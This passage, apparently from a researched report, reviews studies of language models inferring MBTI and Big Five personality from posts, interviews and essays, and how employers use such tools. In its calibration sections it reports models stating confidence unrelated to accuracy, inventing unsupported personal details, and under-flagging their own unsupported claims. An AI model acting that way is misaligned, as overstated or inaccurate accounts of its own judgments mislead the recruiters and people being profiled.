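The annotators' instructions make this problem worse. They list exclamation marks and the word "we" as signs of extraversion, conventional grammar as a sign of judging, and casual writing with occasional lapses as a sign of perceiving. An annotator following them could label someone as perceiving just for careless typing. In all three datasets, the annotators labelled more users as extraverted than had labelled themselves that way, and Li and colleagues suggest that social media encourages extraverted behaviour. If that is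 the reason, the new labels partly reflect the effect of social media rather than the users' personalities.

Even perfect readers would produce some disagreement, because a person's MBTI letters can change when they retake the test. The annotators' judgments therefore cannot show how many users had the wrong type.

In one practical test of their labels, Li and colleagues had a language model judge whether a post's writer was under severe stress. Accuracy rose from 72.1 to 74.0 percent when the model also received a soft personality estimate, and to 73.4 percent when it received ordinary MBTI letters instead. But the estimate came from the same post, so the gain may come from making the model consider the post twice, which makes it weak evidence that the labels are true.

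In an earlier study, Štajner and Yenikent asked paid online workers for their MBTI type and for short texts about their hobbies and holidays, then had two experts assign types from the texts. The experts agreed well with each other but poorly with the types the workers reported. Readers can evidently agree about a writer's personality even when a questionnaire gives a different result.

The two researchers concluded that questionnaire types are poor labels for text and proposed replacing them with four questions, each answered on a five-point scale. One question is whether a person prefers holidays with company or quiet time alone. They collected answers from 1,038 people, after discarding roughly a third of submissions because they contained text copied from the internet. Experts who read a sample of the texts made judgments that matched the writers' answers in 67 to 90 percent of cases.

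The short questions agreed well with the experts' judgments, but both drew on the same information about people's hobbies and holidays. The questions agreed less well with Myers-Briggs type among the 340 people who knew theirs. On extraversion/introversion (E/I), the two matched for 74 percent of people, excluding those who chose the middle answer. About 74 percent of the 340 were introverts, so calling everyone an introvert would have done about as well.

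Both projects produce labels that software can predict more easily, because the answer is visible in the text. A recruiter or a partner wants to know what someone is like offline, so a model's predictions would have to match evidence from outside the posts, such as the person's behaviour or the judgment of people who know them.

### Newer results on cleaned text

Removing type names does not always bring accuracy down to the Twitter level. In *Who Are You Behind the Screen?*, Shahnazari and Ayyoubzadeh (2025) deleted explicit mentions of types from 138,866 Telegram messages by 1,602 users. Their best model, RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, still identified the whole type for 49 percent of messages, while the most common type, INFJ, made up only 16 percent.

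The model classified single messages, and the average user wrote 87 of them. If one person's messages appeared in both the training and test sets, the model could identify the writer and repeat the type it had already seen. Accuracy on single letters was between 71 and 81 percent, which would give only 32 percent for a whole type if errors on each letter were independent. The actual figure was higher, so the model tended to get all four letters right together. It may have been identifying writers, but errors can also cluster for other reasons.

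The paper's abstract reports an accuracy of 86 percent instead of 49 percent, but the higher figure covers only the 26 percent of the data on which the model was most confident. For a particular person, the model would usually give either no answer or a less reliable one.

In *From Classification to Ranking* (2026), Cao, Liu and colleagues deleted words that name MBTI types from the Kaggle and PANDORA data. They trained a fairly small language model to list the three most likely types in order, with partial credit during training for types that share letters with the stated type. They report better results than earlier systems on the standard benchmarks. But a list of three types should be compared with a baseline that also lists three. In the Telegram data, a program that always listed INFJ, INTP and INFP would include the stated type for 48 percent of messages.

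Deleting type words also does not change the labels or how people were chosen. Cao and colleagues still test on PersonalityCafe members and Reddit users who display their type.

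## How well language models read traits from text

Studies of the Big Five avoid several of the problems with Myers-Briggs data. Researchers usually give participants a questionnaire and compare continuous scores, rather than relying on forum members to name their own type. These studies show that language models can find some information about personality in text, but how much they find depends heavily on the kind of text and why the person produced it.

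### Speaking and writing for a study

*Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text* (Wright, Ringwald and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest case for personality inference. One group of participants said aloud whatever was passing through their minds, and another recorded short video diaries every day. The University of Michigan's *Say what's on your mind, and AI can tell* gives the total as more than 160 people. The researchers gave the text to seven commercial language models, without examples or training, and asked each model to answer personality questions the way the speaker would.

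The models' scores matched participants' own questionnaire scores at least as closely as some well-established alternatives do, including ratings by people who know the participant and models trained specially for the task. Results varied between the seven models, and the average of all their scores agreed best with the questionnaires.

The scores also predicted people's emotions, stress and social behaviour, and whether they had received a mental health diagnosis or sought treatment. These predictions are better evidence of validity than agreement with a questionnaire alone. But some of these outcomes overlap with the text. Someone who describes a stressful day in a diary will probably also report stress in a survey about that day.

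The university's article claims that AI may understand people better than their close family and friends do, but later says the study did not test AI against judgments from friends or family. The comparison relies on published figures for how closely such judgments usually match self-ratings. Di Cursi and colleagues describe an experiment that made the comparison directly, in which 155 Czech participants each wrote four short letters. By their account, the participants' partners and two outside raters judged the participants' traits more accurately than GPT-4 did. The experimenters themselves called the model's performance competitive.

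The participants in Wright and colleagues' study knew that researchers would analyse what they said. *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries* (Ringwald, Taxali and colleagues, 2026) describes the diary group as 108 adults aged 18 to 40. Each recorded about fifteen entries averaging 120 words, or about 1,800 words in total. The researchers asked them to describe the most significant event of the day, who was there, how they behaved and how they felt. Personality questionnaires cover much the same things, but a social media post may contain none of them.

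Ringwald and colleagues used these diaries to rate psychological problems, such as negative emotion and social withdrawal, instead of the Big Five. The average ratings from six models correlated at 0.42 with the participants' own daily ratings over the same few weeks, and at 0.28 with a questionnaire from the start of the study. The lower figure is more relevant to anyone who wants to know what a person is usually like.

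Trait scores based on conversations designed to reveal personality can also correlate fairly highly with test results. In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?*, Matšenas, Lello and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash hold twenty short chats with each participant, four for each trait. In one chat, it asked whether the person would rather be alone or call a friend after an exhausting day. A separate model scored the transcripts, and its scores correlated with results from a 50-question personality test at 0.38 for agreeableness, the lowest of the traits, to 0.58 for extraversion, the highest.

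Only 33 people completed that study, so the figures are imprecise. The 95 percent confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.30 to 0.77 for extraversion and from about 0.04 to 0.64 for agreeableness.

### Ordinary social media posts

A 2018 meta-analysis by Azucar, Marengo and Settanni combined studies of models trained specifically to predict personality traits from digital footprints, which include Likes and pictures as well as text. The average correlation between predicted and questionnaire scores ranged from about 0.29 to 0.40, depending on the trait.

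GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 came close to that range without any training for the task when Peters and Matz gave them Facebook status updates. The average correlation was 0.27 for GPT-3.5 and 0.31 for GPT-4. Correlations for individual traits ranged from 0.22, for conscientiousness with GPT-3.5, to 0.33, for openness with GPT-4. Peters and Matz compare these results with an average of 0.37 for an earlier model that other researchers had trained on the same source of data.

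These results are now historical, since the models date from 2023 and the users wrote their updates between 2007 and 2012. The users were also unusually well suited to such a test because they had chosen to install a personality-testing app, completed all 100 questions and posted at least 200 updates.

Marengo and colleagues used newer posts and models, and found lower correlations. They gave GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro two years of Facebook activity, ending in early 2018, from 1,214 Italian users. Even after they averaged both models' ratings across both years, the correlations with questionnaire scores ranged from 0.13 for neuroticism to 0.23 for extraversion. The abstract gives higher figures, from 0.18 to 0.31, because the researchers corrected them for measurement error in the questionnaire.

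The two models agreed with each other much more than either agreed with the users. The models' ratings correlated with each other at 0.58 to 0.83 when the researchers combined both years of posts. Someone who checks one chatbot's judgment against another's may therefore take their agreement as confirmation, although both could be making the same mistake.

Language models can also make large errors in the overall level of a trait when they rate real posts. On conscientiousness, the combined ratings missed the users' own scores by an average of 2.01 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.05 for random guesses between 1 and 7. The models did much better than random guessing on openness, with an average error of 0.98 against 1.90. But random guessing is an easy standard to beat, because people's scores are not spread evenly along the scale.

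### Weak results from interviews and benchmarks

Longer and more personal text does not guarantee a better result. For *Benchmarking Personality Inference in Large Language Models Using Real-World Conversations*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 555 interviews with American adults and analysed 518. The interviews dealt with recent experiences, often stressful ones, and averaged almost 3,000 words. The researchers tested GPT-5 mini, GPT-4.1 mini, and one version each of Llama and DeepSeek.

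The highest correlation between the models' ratings and people's ratings of themselves was 0.27, for the questionnaire item "tends to be lazy". The highest for a whole trait was 0.25, for conscientiousness. Some correlations were negative. On the item "is outgoing, sociable", every model tended to give higher ratings to people who rated themselves lower.

The answers were nevertheless very consistent. Zhu and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 mini three times on the interviews of 50 participants, changing only the order of the segments. Agreement between the runs ranged from 0.81 to 1.00 across the five traits, where 1 means identical scores. A user who repeated the request would see nearly the same profile, even if it was wrong.

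In one interview, a participant described a week of recruitment events, group activities and time with friends. The model rated their extraversion at 4.5 out of 5, but the participant's own score was 2.0. The model had apparently treated an unusually busy week as evidence of a lasting trait.

Di Cursi and colleagues also got weak results when they tested GPT-4 and four small open models. They used student essays, Facebook updates and Reddit posts, and asked the models only whether each trait was present or absent. No combination of model and prompt was consistently reliable, and none beat the strongest systems from before large language models. They concluded that off-the-shelf models were not yet suitable for predicting personality from text.

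Their findings also differ from the Facebook studies on which traits are easiest to infer. In their tests, models did relatively well on openness and agreeableness but had trouble with extraversion, the trait on which Marengo and colleagues got their highest correlation. A model's success on a trait in one dataset is therefore a poor predictor of its success on the same trait elsewhere.

### Why the results differ

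The purpose of the text probably explains much of the variation. Di Cursi and colleagues describe another study by Peters, in which 600 Americans talked to GPT-4. When the chatbot's role was to assess the user's personality, its scores correlated with a questionnaire at about 0.44 on average. Its results were worst when it acted as an ordinary assistant. The model and the questionnaire were the same, so the difference came from the conversation. Ordinary posts are more like the assistant chats, because nobody has asked the writer to reveal their personality.

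Text length matters mainly when the text is very short. In the interview study, GPT-4.1 mini's correlations were mostly below 0.06 when it was given only about the first 100 words. They were highest, at up to 0.22, with about 1,000 words, and the complete interview did not improve them. Peters and Matz also found that most correlations came close to their maximum well before the model had processed all 200 updates. The Reddit texts in Di Cursi and colleagues' test had a median length of 25 words, so failure on them is unsurprising.

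Some of the disagreement comes from random error in the questionnaires. The standard correction for it is

corrected *r* = observed *r* / √(reliability of the questionnaire)

Marengo and colleagues used a ten-item questionnaire with two questions per trait. Its estimated reliability for openness was 0.42, and correcting for this raises the observed correlation from 0.20 to 0.31. Across all five traits, the correction raises the average correlation from about 0.17 to 0.25, which is much closer to the 0.31 that Peters and Matz, who used a 100-item questionnaire, found for GPT-4. The correction may be too large, because short questionnaires often use deliberately different questions to cover a broad trait, which can make the reliability estimate too low.

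Zhu and colleagues also used a ten-item questionnaire, but its errors cannot explain correlations close to zero. Another possible cause is that they removed punctuation and very common words from the interviews, using a standard list that includes "I" and "not". Without "not", a sentence such as "I am not organised" loses its meaning.

A later study by the same group suggests that this was not the main problem. In *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models*, Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 mini the same interviews in conversational form, with the interviewer's questions included. The highest correlation was only 0.158, for conscientiousness, and the correlation for extraversion was again slightly negative.

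More elaborate prompts have had mixed results. In the 2025 study, Zhu and colleagues asked models to look for clues and reason about them before giving a score. Accuracy did not consistently improve, and the models agreed with each other much less. When Di Cursi and colleagues added detailed descriptions of each trait to their prompts, the models gave fewer unusable answers but were more likely to say that a trait was present.

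Training on labelled examples makes a larger difference. *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* found that agreement with questionnaires was lowest for untrained models and rose as researchers adapted the models more closely to the task. In their 2026 study, Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini on about four fifths of the interviews and tested it on the rest. In the better of two runs, the correlation reached 0.718 for conscientiousness and 0.631 for agreeableness.

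Those are the highest correlations in any of these studies, but they may not all reflect personality. The interviews came from five different groups, including firefighters, first-year students and people with multiple sclerosis, and some of the questions were specific to each group. If the groups had different average scores, a trained model could improve its predictions just by identifying which group a person belonged to. Testing the model within each group would show whether this happened. The fine-tuned model's correlation for openness was also negative in both runs, and its correlation for extraversion was 0.389 in one run and 0.172 in the other.

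The models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures do not measure what the best models of late 2026 can do. Newer models may well find more in the same text, but they can't recover information that the writer never put there. The results for earlier generations also do not show steady progress, since GPT-5 mini did worse on interviews than GPT-3.5 had done on Facebook posts.

### What a correlation means for one person

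The arcsine formula for retaking a questionnaire, 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π, also applies here, under the same assumptions. It gives the chance that a program and a questionnaire put someone on the same side of the median, where *r* is the correlation between their scores. That chance is about 60 percent at *r* = 0.3 and about 63 percent at *r* = 0.4.

The table applies the formula to the best result for any trait in each study.

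| Study | Text | Best correlation | Right side of the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, 2026, untrained model | Interviews | 0.16 | 55% |
| Marengo and colleagues | Facebook posts | 0.23 | 57% |
| Zhu and colleagues, 2025 | Interviews | 0.25 | 58% |
| Peters and Matz | Facebook posts | 0.33 | 61% |
| Matšenas and colleagues | Guided chats | 0.58 | 70% |
| Zhu and colleagues, 2026, fine-tuned model | Interviews | 0.72 | 76% |

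This conversion also removes some of the apparent disagreement between studies, which comes from judging similar performance by different standards. Peters and Matz found an average correlation of 0.31, or about 60 percent accuracy, and concluded that language models can infer psychological traits. Di Cursi and colleagues concluded that language models are not yet suitable for the task, and found that the new models failed to beat older systems, which were typically around 60 percent accurate.

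A profile that covers more traits is more likely to contain an error. If the errors were independent, a program at *r* = 0.3 would place someone on the right side of the median for all five traits about 8 percent of the time, compared with about 3 percent for guessing.

A numerical score hides just as much uncertainty. Suppose questionnaire scores for a trait average 50, with a standard deviation of 10, so about 95 percent of people score between 30 and 70. A program whose predictions have a correlation of 0.3 with those scores predicts exactly 50 from someone's posts. That person's questionnaire score then has a 95 percent chance of falling between 31 and 69, a range one point narrower at each end than the range for everyone.

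People with extreme traits are only slightly easier to classify. Someone who scores two standard deviations above the average on extraversion is more extraverted than about 98 percent of people. The program would still put that person in the introverted half about 26 percent of the time at *r* = 0.3 and about 19 percent of the time at *r* = 0.4.

An employer might use the program to pick the 10 percent of applicants with the highest predicted conscientiousness. At *r* = 0.3, about 22 percent of those chosen would score in the top tenth on the questionnaire, compared with 10 percent if the employer chose at random. But about 29 percent would score below the median applicant.

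The same correlation is much more useful for groups. The applicants in that example would score about half a standard deviation higher on average than the others, a difference that a researcher could easily detect in a large sample. An advertiser can profit from being right slightly more often than chance across millions of people because each wrong guess costs very little, whereas a single wrong guess in hiring can lose an applicant the job.

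### Whose traits the models misread

Peters and Matz measured differences by gender and age. In their sample, women rated themselves slightly more agreeable than men did, by about 0.15 standard deviations (converted from the test statistics). GPT-4 rated the women's posts as more agreeable by about 0.9 standard deviations, roughly six times the self-reported gap. It also rated women as more open, conscientious and extraverted, although the questionnaires showed no such differences. Women reported clearly higher neuroticism than men, but the models' ratings showed no significant gap.

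GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both made larger errors for men on conscientiousness, agreeableness and neuroticism, and GPT-4 made larger errors for women on extraversion. Peters and Matz could not tell whether the cause was bias in the models' training data or a real difference in how men and women express themselves online.

The correlations, however, did not differ significantly between men and women, so the models could rank men against other men about as well as women against other women. But a man and a woman who describe themselves as equally agreeable would typically get different scores, and a recruiter who sorted all applicants by that score would favour the woman.

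Age differences were smaller and less consistent. GPT-3.5 made larger errors for older users on openness and conscientiousness, but smaller ones on agreeableness. The size of GPT-4's errors did not differ significantly by age. Peters and Matz divided the sample at its median age, and the average user was 24, so the comparison provides little evidence about people in middle age or later.

A correction that works for one population can make the results worse for another. On Facebook posts, GPT-4 and later models rated people as less agreeable and conscientious than they rated themselves. On the interviews, models rated people too high on the same two traits. Raising everyone's scores on these traits to correct the Facebook error would increase the error on the interviews.

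These studies do not isolate the effect of language. The correlations for Italian posts were lower than those for English posts, but the two studies also used different questionnaires, models and numbers of posts. Marengo and colleagues also controlled for sex and age, while Peters and Matz did not in their main analysis. The lower correlations therefore do not show that the models work less well in Italian. None of these studies measured accuracy by dialect, and the University of Michigan notes that Wright and colleagues did not test for differences by age, gender or race.

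The studies also did not compare what the same person writes for different audiences, such as colleagues and close friends. The nearest evidence comes from Marengo and colleagues, who compared two consecutive years of Facebook activity. When they averaged both models' ratings, one year's scores correlated with the next year's at 0.44 to 0.60. In most cases, two models reading the same year of posts agreed more closely than that, so what a person happened to post in a given year affected the result more than the choice of model did.

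People also leave some traits out of what they write or say. In the diary study, Ringwald and colleagues found that the models' ratings of antagonism (hostile and callous behaviour) reflected immoral and impulsive conduct less than the participants' own ratings did. They suggest that people rarely mention such behaviour when talking about their day but admit to it on a questionnaire.

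## Why the results look more certain than they are

A chatbot generates the confidence figure it attaches to a personality profile, such as 0.8, in the same way as the rest of its text. If it returns the same profile when asked again, that is evidence only of consistency. Its explanation of how the posts led to the profile can be fluent and sound sensible whether or not the profile is correct. Users may still take any of these as a sign that the profile is right.

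### What "90 percent confident" should mean

A program is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose a program assigns 90% confidence to each of 100 personality profiles, but only 60 are right. It is overconfident by 30 percentage points, and a recruiter who trusted the 90% figure would expect about 10 wrong profiles when there are actually 40.

The program could correct this by marking every profile "60% confident". It would then be calibrated, but the recruiter still couldn't tell the 60 right profiles from the 40 wrong ones. To help with that, the program would also have to give right profiles higher confidence than wrong ones.

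The weak link between posts and traits limits how confident a program should ever be. Take a program whose extraversion scores correlate with questionnaire scores at *r* = 0.3, about what Peters and Matz found on Facebook. If scores follow a bell curve, the chance that it puts a person on the correct side of the median is

Φ(*r*·*z* / √(1 − *r*²))

Here *z* is the distance between the program's prediction for that person and its average prediction, in standard deviations, and Φ(*x*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below *x*. When *z* is 1, the chance is 62 percent. It reaches 90 percent only when *z* is about 4.1, as it is for roughly one person in 20,000. Confidence of 70 percent would be justified for only about one person in ten. At *r* = 0.58, the best result from the guided chats, 90 percent confidence would be justified for about 7 percent of people.

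Software can also imply too much certainty without stating a confidence, by giving extreme scores, as many models did on MBTIBench.

### ChatGPT's confidence in its own judgments

Piastra and Catellani (2025), in *On the emergent capabilities of ChatGPT 4 to estimate personality traits*, tested whether the model knows when its judgments are good. They gave GPT-4o essays by 2,347 psychology students, who had written down whatever came to mind for 20 minutes, and up to 100 tweets from each of 294 Twitter users. For each trait, the model returned a score and a confidence between 0 and 1. These were the results on Twitter with the basic prompt:

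| Trait | Average confidence | Correlation with questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Openness | 0.79 | −0.03 |
| Neuroticism | 0.70 | 0.27 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.66 | 0.22 |
| Agreeableness | 0.66 | 0.11 |

The model's confidence was highest for the two traits with the lowest correlations. On the essays, the correlations were more even, at 0.24 to 0.29, and average confidence ranged from 0.66 to 0.82. Confidence tended to rise with the score, but the scores given with more confidence were, if anything, less accurate.

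The researchers then gave the model fewer and fewer tweets. The correlations fell towards zero, but the model's confidence stayed relatively high. A user who pasted in a handful of posts would get little warning that this was too few.

A confidence of 0.8 has no exact meaning because the prompt did not define how close a score had to be to count as right. The study therefore cannot show that the model was overconfident by a particular number of points. But the model's confidence did not rise as its errors shrank, as it should have.

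The same results show that a prediction can be useless even when its accuracy figure looks respectable. One of the study's measures is 1 minus the typical error, on a scale of length 1. For openness on Twitter, this was 0.78, although the model's scores were almost unrelated to the users' self-ratings. Most users rated themselves as fairly open, and the model gave most of them high scores too. Giving every user the group's average score would have done better, at about 0.85.

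### Tests of newer models

Overconfidence also occurs in tasks other than inferring personality. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study of various tasks, found that models' confidence exceeds their accuracy on average.

Lin, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *AI YOU Town*, measured calibration on Big Five traits using expected calibration error. This measure groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy, weighted by group size. The invented program with 60 right profiles out of 100 has an error of 0.30. On Reddit posts from PANDORA, the error was 0.11 for GPT-5.4, 0.12 for Qwen-3.6-Max and 0.28 for OLMo-3-7B, a small open model. On student essays, the same models had errors of 0.33, 0.36 and 0.38. The essays had yes-or-no labels instead of scores, which may explain part of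 the difference, but good calibration on the Reddit posts did not carry over to the essays.

A test on age has the advantage of an undisputed right answer. Brianne Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, asked six models to match three short exam answers about happiness to their writers, who were 17, 28 and 45. The youngest writer's answer was the most formal. Random matching would get a third right on average.

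| Model | Answers matched correctly | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% |

GPT-5.6 Sol looks almost perfectly calibrated, but its confidence had no detectable relation to which of its answers were right. It resembles the program that marks every profile "60% confident". Only Claude Fable 5 gave higher confidence to its correct answers, and only slightly (*r* = 0.12), while Gemini, Grok and GPT-4o gave higher confidence to their wrong ones. The percentages are not error rates for ordinary writing, because they come from only three texts, which run against the stereotype that formal writers are older.

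Models also add personal details without evidence. Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, gave twelve models three facts about each of 150 invented people and asked for things such as a dating profile or a description of the person's apartment. A separate model classified between 35 and 49 percent of each model's claims as going beyond the evidence, and a human annotator agreed with its classifications on 95 percent of 400 sampled claims. Some of the tasks encourage invention, and an unsupported claim about a real person could still be true.

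The models then checked their own claims. Qwen3-8B flagged 13 percent of its claims as unsupported, while the judge flagged 49 percent. Models that flagged fewer of their own claims tended to make more unsupported ones, although twelve models are too few to establish this firmly. Within a single model, the self-check separated supported from unsupported claims better than chance, so it may help to filter one model's output but not to choose between models.

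A trained classifier's confidence can be more informative than a chatbot's. The classifier uses what it learned in training to calculate a probability for each personality type, whereas a chatbot asked how confident it is writes a number as part of its reply. Shahnazari and Ayyoubzadeh's Telegram classifier was much more accurate on the messages where it was most confident. If it was recognising individual writers, though, this may not hold for people whose messages weren't in its training data.

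### Repeated answers and fluent reasons

A model can give the same wrong profile every time it is asked, so consistent answers don't show that a profile is accurate. Zhu and colleagues got nearly identical but inaccurate scores from repeated runs on their interviews. A developer can also make answers more repeatable by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses words. Piastra and Catellani set it to zero and averaged four runs to smooth out the remaining variation, but averaging doesn't remove mistakes that every run shares.

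Asking a model for reasons does not reliably help either. Lin and colleagues had three models score traits on two datasets, both directly and after examining the evidence in each text. The average error was slightly larger with reasoning in all six comparisons, and calibration was worse in five. A reader who saw the reasoning might still trust the score more.

In Lee's age test, the models also had to explain their choices after learning the right answers. DeepSeek V4 used a form of the word "stereotype" in 68 of 114 explanations, far more than any other model, and often to criticise its own reasoning. Yet in the basic version of the test it had the lowest accuracy and the highest confidence. Each session started afresh, so the model could not learn from its explanations, but they show that a model can describe a mistake well and still be prone to it.

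### The Forer effect

People often judge a personality profile by whether they recognise themselves in it. Forer (1949), in *The Fallacy of Personal Validation*, tested whether that recognition shows that a profile is accurate. He gave the 39 students in his introductory psychology class a questionnaire about their hobbies, reading and ambitions. A week later, he gave each student a personality sketch with their name on it. The sketches were identical apart from the names, and most of their 13 statements came from an astrology book sold at newsstands.

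Before learning this, the students rated the sketch from 0 to 5 for how well it revealed their basic characteristics. The average was 4.26, and 34 of the 39 gave it a 4 or a 5. They marked an average of 10.2 of the 13 statements as true of themselves. One student accepted only five statements and gave the sketch a 2, but still rated the questionnaire a 4. Across the class, ratings of the questionnaire were not significantly related to how many statements students accepted.

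The statements seemed accurate because they apply to almost everyone. For example, 34 students marked as true a statement that they were sometimes "extroverted, affable, sociable" and at other times "introverted, wary, reserved". Such a statement can be correct without giving any reason to call someone an extravert or an introvert. Psychologists now call people's readiness to accept such descriptions the Forer effect or the Barnum effect, after the showman P. T. Barnum.

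The experiment used one small class whose teacher had vouched for the test, and no student received a genuine profile for comparison. It shows only that we cannot tell from people's approval whether a profile is accurate or generic, so some profiles people like may still be accurate. A better test also shows people descriptions written for others, as The Myers-Briggs Company did when it asked participants to rate several type descriptions.

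Professional experience may not protect readers from the Barnum effect. Cal State Fullerton's *The Barnum Effect*, a university teaching page, cites a 1958 study by Stagner in which personnel managers also showed the effect. *Personality assessment usage and mental health among Chinese adolescents* lists features of a description that influence the effect, including flattering content, a scientific source and a professional procedure. An AI-generated profile can easily appear to have all three.

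### Accepting an algorithm's profile

Warshaw, Matthews and colleagues (2015), in *Can an algorithm know the "real you"?*, showed people profiles that a working system had generated from their own social media posts. The participants were 18 volunteers from a San Francisco Bay Area business, according to Good Times' *You Are What You Post*. They found the profiles "creepily accurate" and felt unqualified to change them much because they trusted the algorithm as an expert. Springer, Hollis and Whittaker (2017), in *Dice in the Black Box*, add that users hesitated to correct a profile even when they disagreed with it. One participant said, "At the end of the day, that's who the system says I am". The profiles may have been partly right, so this study alone does not show that people would accept a false one.

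Springer and colleagues asked twelve people to write about three recent events that had affected them emotionally, while a gauge on the screen supposedly measured how positive or negative their writing was. The gauge actually moved at random. The median rating of its accuracy was 5 out of 7, or "slightly accurate". Some participants typed happy words to test the gauge and still believed in it, and one explained a mismatch by writing, "I did not give it enough to work with". This was a small pilot about mood rather than personality, but it shows how people can excuse a system's errors even when they know the right answer.

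People can also accept two different profiles of themselves. In Matšenas and colleagues' study, the 33 participants rated both their chatbot and questionnaire results at about 4 out of 5 for accuracy. Yet the two sets of agreeableness scores correlated at only 0.38, which by the arcsine formula would put about 38 percent of people above the median on one measure and below it on the other. Participants who found one set of results accurate tended to find the other accurate too, so the ratings may partly reflect how readily a person accepts any profile.

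People find a false result more convincing when it flatters them. Lee, Amores and colleagues (2024), in *Super-intelligence or Superstition?*, gave 238 people invented predictions about their own future investing, supposedly from AI, astrology or a personality test. Women with a bachelor's degree who received favourable predictions, the study's reference group, rated the AI predictions about 5.1 out of 7 for validity. Unfavourable predictions scored 1.2 points lower. Participants rated the personality predictions about as valid as the AI ones, and the astrology predictions less valid. The researchers found no evidence that more analytical thinkers were less likely to believe the AI predictions.

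Belief in such a system can also affect decisions. Agudo and Matute (2021), in *The influence of algorithms on political and dating decisions*, repeated Forer's trick with a fictitious algorithm. In their first experiment, 441 people answered dummy personality questions and received the same vague report, and most found the algorithm moderately to highly accurate. They then saw photographs of eight invented politicians. For one group, four of the photographs carried a badge reading "+90% compatibility", and people in this group were more willing to vote for those four politicians. The other group saw no badges and had no such preference. Participants knew nothing about the candidates except their faces, so the badge would probably matter less in a real election. Everyone had received the fake report, so the experiment does not show whether the badge would have worked without it.

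### Whether warnings and ranges help

Experiments on other kinds of judgment suggest that telling people about a system's limits has only modest or uneven effects. In *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, participants compared faces with the help of an algorithm described as either 95 or 65 percent accurate. Before the task, 69 percent of people in both groups said they would trust an algorithm to identify a person. Afterwards, 53 percent of those given the higher accuracy figure said so, compared with 45 percent of those given the lower one. A 30-point difference in stated accuracy therefore came with only an 8-point difference in trust. The effect could be smaller or larger for personality, where a reader has no photographs to compare.

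In *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart*, Springer and Whittaker (2018) studied a working system that detected emotion in text. Explaining how it worked made some users think it was more accurate and others think it was less accurate.

Readers also cannot easily tell whether they have discounted a bad result. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, a biased algorithm changed people's judgments as much as an accurate one did, but people reported that the accurate one had influenced them more. A recruiter who promises to treat a profile as only a rough guide may therefore give it more weight than they realise.

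Reporting a range is more honest than reporting a single type. Lin and colleagues divided each trait scale into bands and predicted a set of bands instead of one score. They used conformal prediction, which uses a model's errors on people whose scores are known to make the sets wide enough to contain the right answer for a chosen share of people. The target was 90 percent, and the sets contained the right answer for 92 to 98 percent of people, with an average of 2.3 to 2.9 bands in each set. If a set includes bands on both sides of the midpoint, the reader can see that the posts do not justify choosing E or I. But the 90 percent target applies to a group, not to each person in it, and it holds only for people similar to those used to set the width. Someone who pastes a stranger's posts into a chatbot has no group of similar people with known scores from which to set a range.

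Answering "insufficient evidence" avoids giving the reader a false profile, but models don't do it consistently. In Lee's age test, GPT-5.6 Sol declined to answer in 15 sessions, 12 of them when the prompt described the texts as answers from a community-college biology final. The texts were the same in every version, so the refusals depended on how the prompt introduced them. GPT-4o and DeepSeek V4 never declined, so a user who gets a refusal from one model can ask another.

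## Personality inference in hiring and at work

Employers can buy two kinds of software for examining a job applicant's online activity. One estimates what the applicant is like, for example high in openness or weak on teamwork. The other looks for things the applicant has done, such as posting a threat or a racist joke. Sellers often call both kinds screening, but only the second is easy for a recruiter to check. The recruiter can read a flagged post and decide whether it is a threat, but can't confirm or refute an openness score by reading any single post.

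### What employers can buy

*Employers Turn to AI to Screen Candidates’ Social Media* (2026), a briefing for employers by the law firm Fisher Phillips, describes tools that scan an applicant's public posts, analyse their wording and mood, and predict personality traits such as openness, adaptability or leadership potential. Vendors claim that posts reveal a "real" personality that résumés and interviews miss, and that the software saves hours of scrolling. Two well-known products, Humantic AI and Crystal, can also work from a résumé or a LinkedIn profile.

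Some employers extend conduct screening beyond hiring by paying for continuous monitoring of their staff, according to Cyprus Mail's *Your digital past is now part of the job interview* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. They hope to notice threatening or discriminatory behaviour before it becomes a crisis. The software can also link a person to accounts held under an alias by matching usernames, photographs or biographical details, but a wrong match would attribute a stranger's posts to an employee.

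Repeated checks also make a false alarm more likely. Suppose a system flags 1 percent of blameless employees each month. If the errors are independent from month to month, about 45 percent of blameless employees will be flagged at least once within five years.

Screening candidates' conduct often leads to judging their character as well. Ferretly's *The 2026 Employer's Guide to Public Digital Behavior*, a vendor's marketing page, says that public behaviour online holds the most revealing signals about a person's professionalism and judgment. Randstad, a staffing firm, gives the example of a screening that shows a candidate to be very introverted. It says the person might be a poor fit for an outgoing company, and suggests looking into this at the interview rather than rejecting the candidate at once. A recruiter looking only for misconduct, such as threats or insults, would have no reason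 to record introversion.

Saying little online can count against an applicant too. 4 Corner Resources (2026), another staffing firm, reports that the company RefAssured is building software to flag candidates with suspiciously little online presence. Such a tool would not distinguish someone who deleted their accounts for privacy, or to escape a stalker, from someone with something to hide.

### How many employers use it

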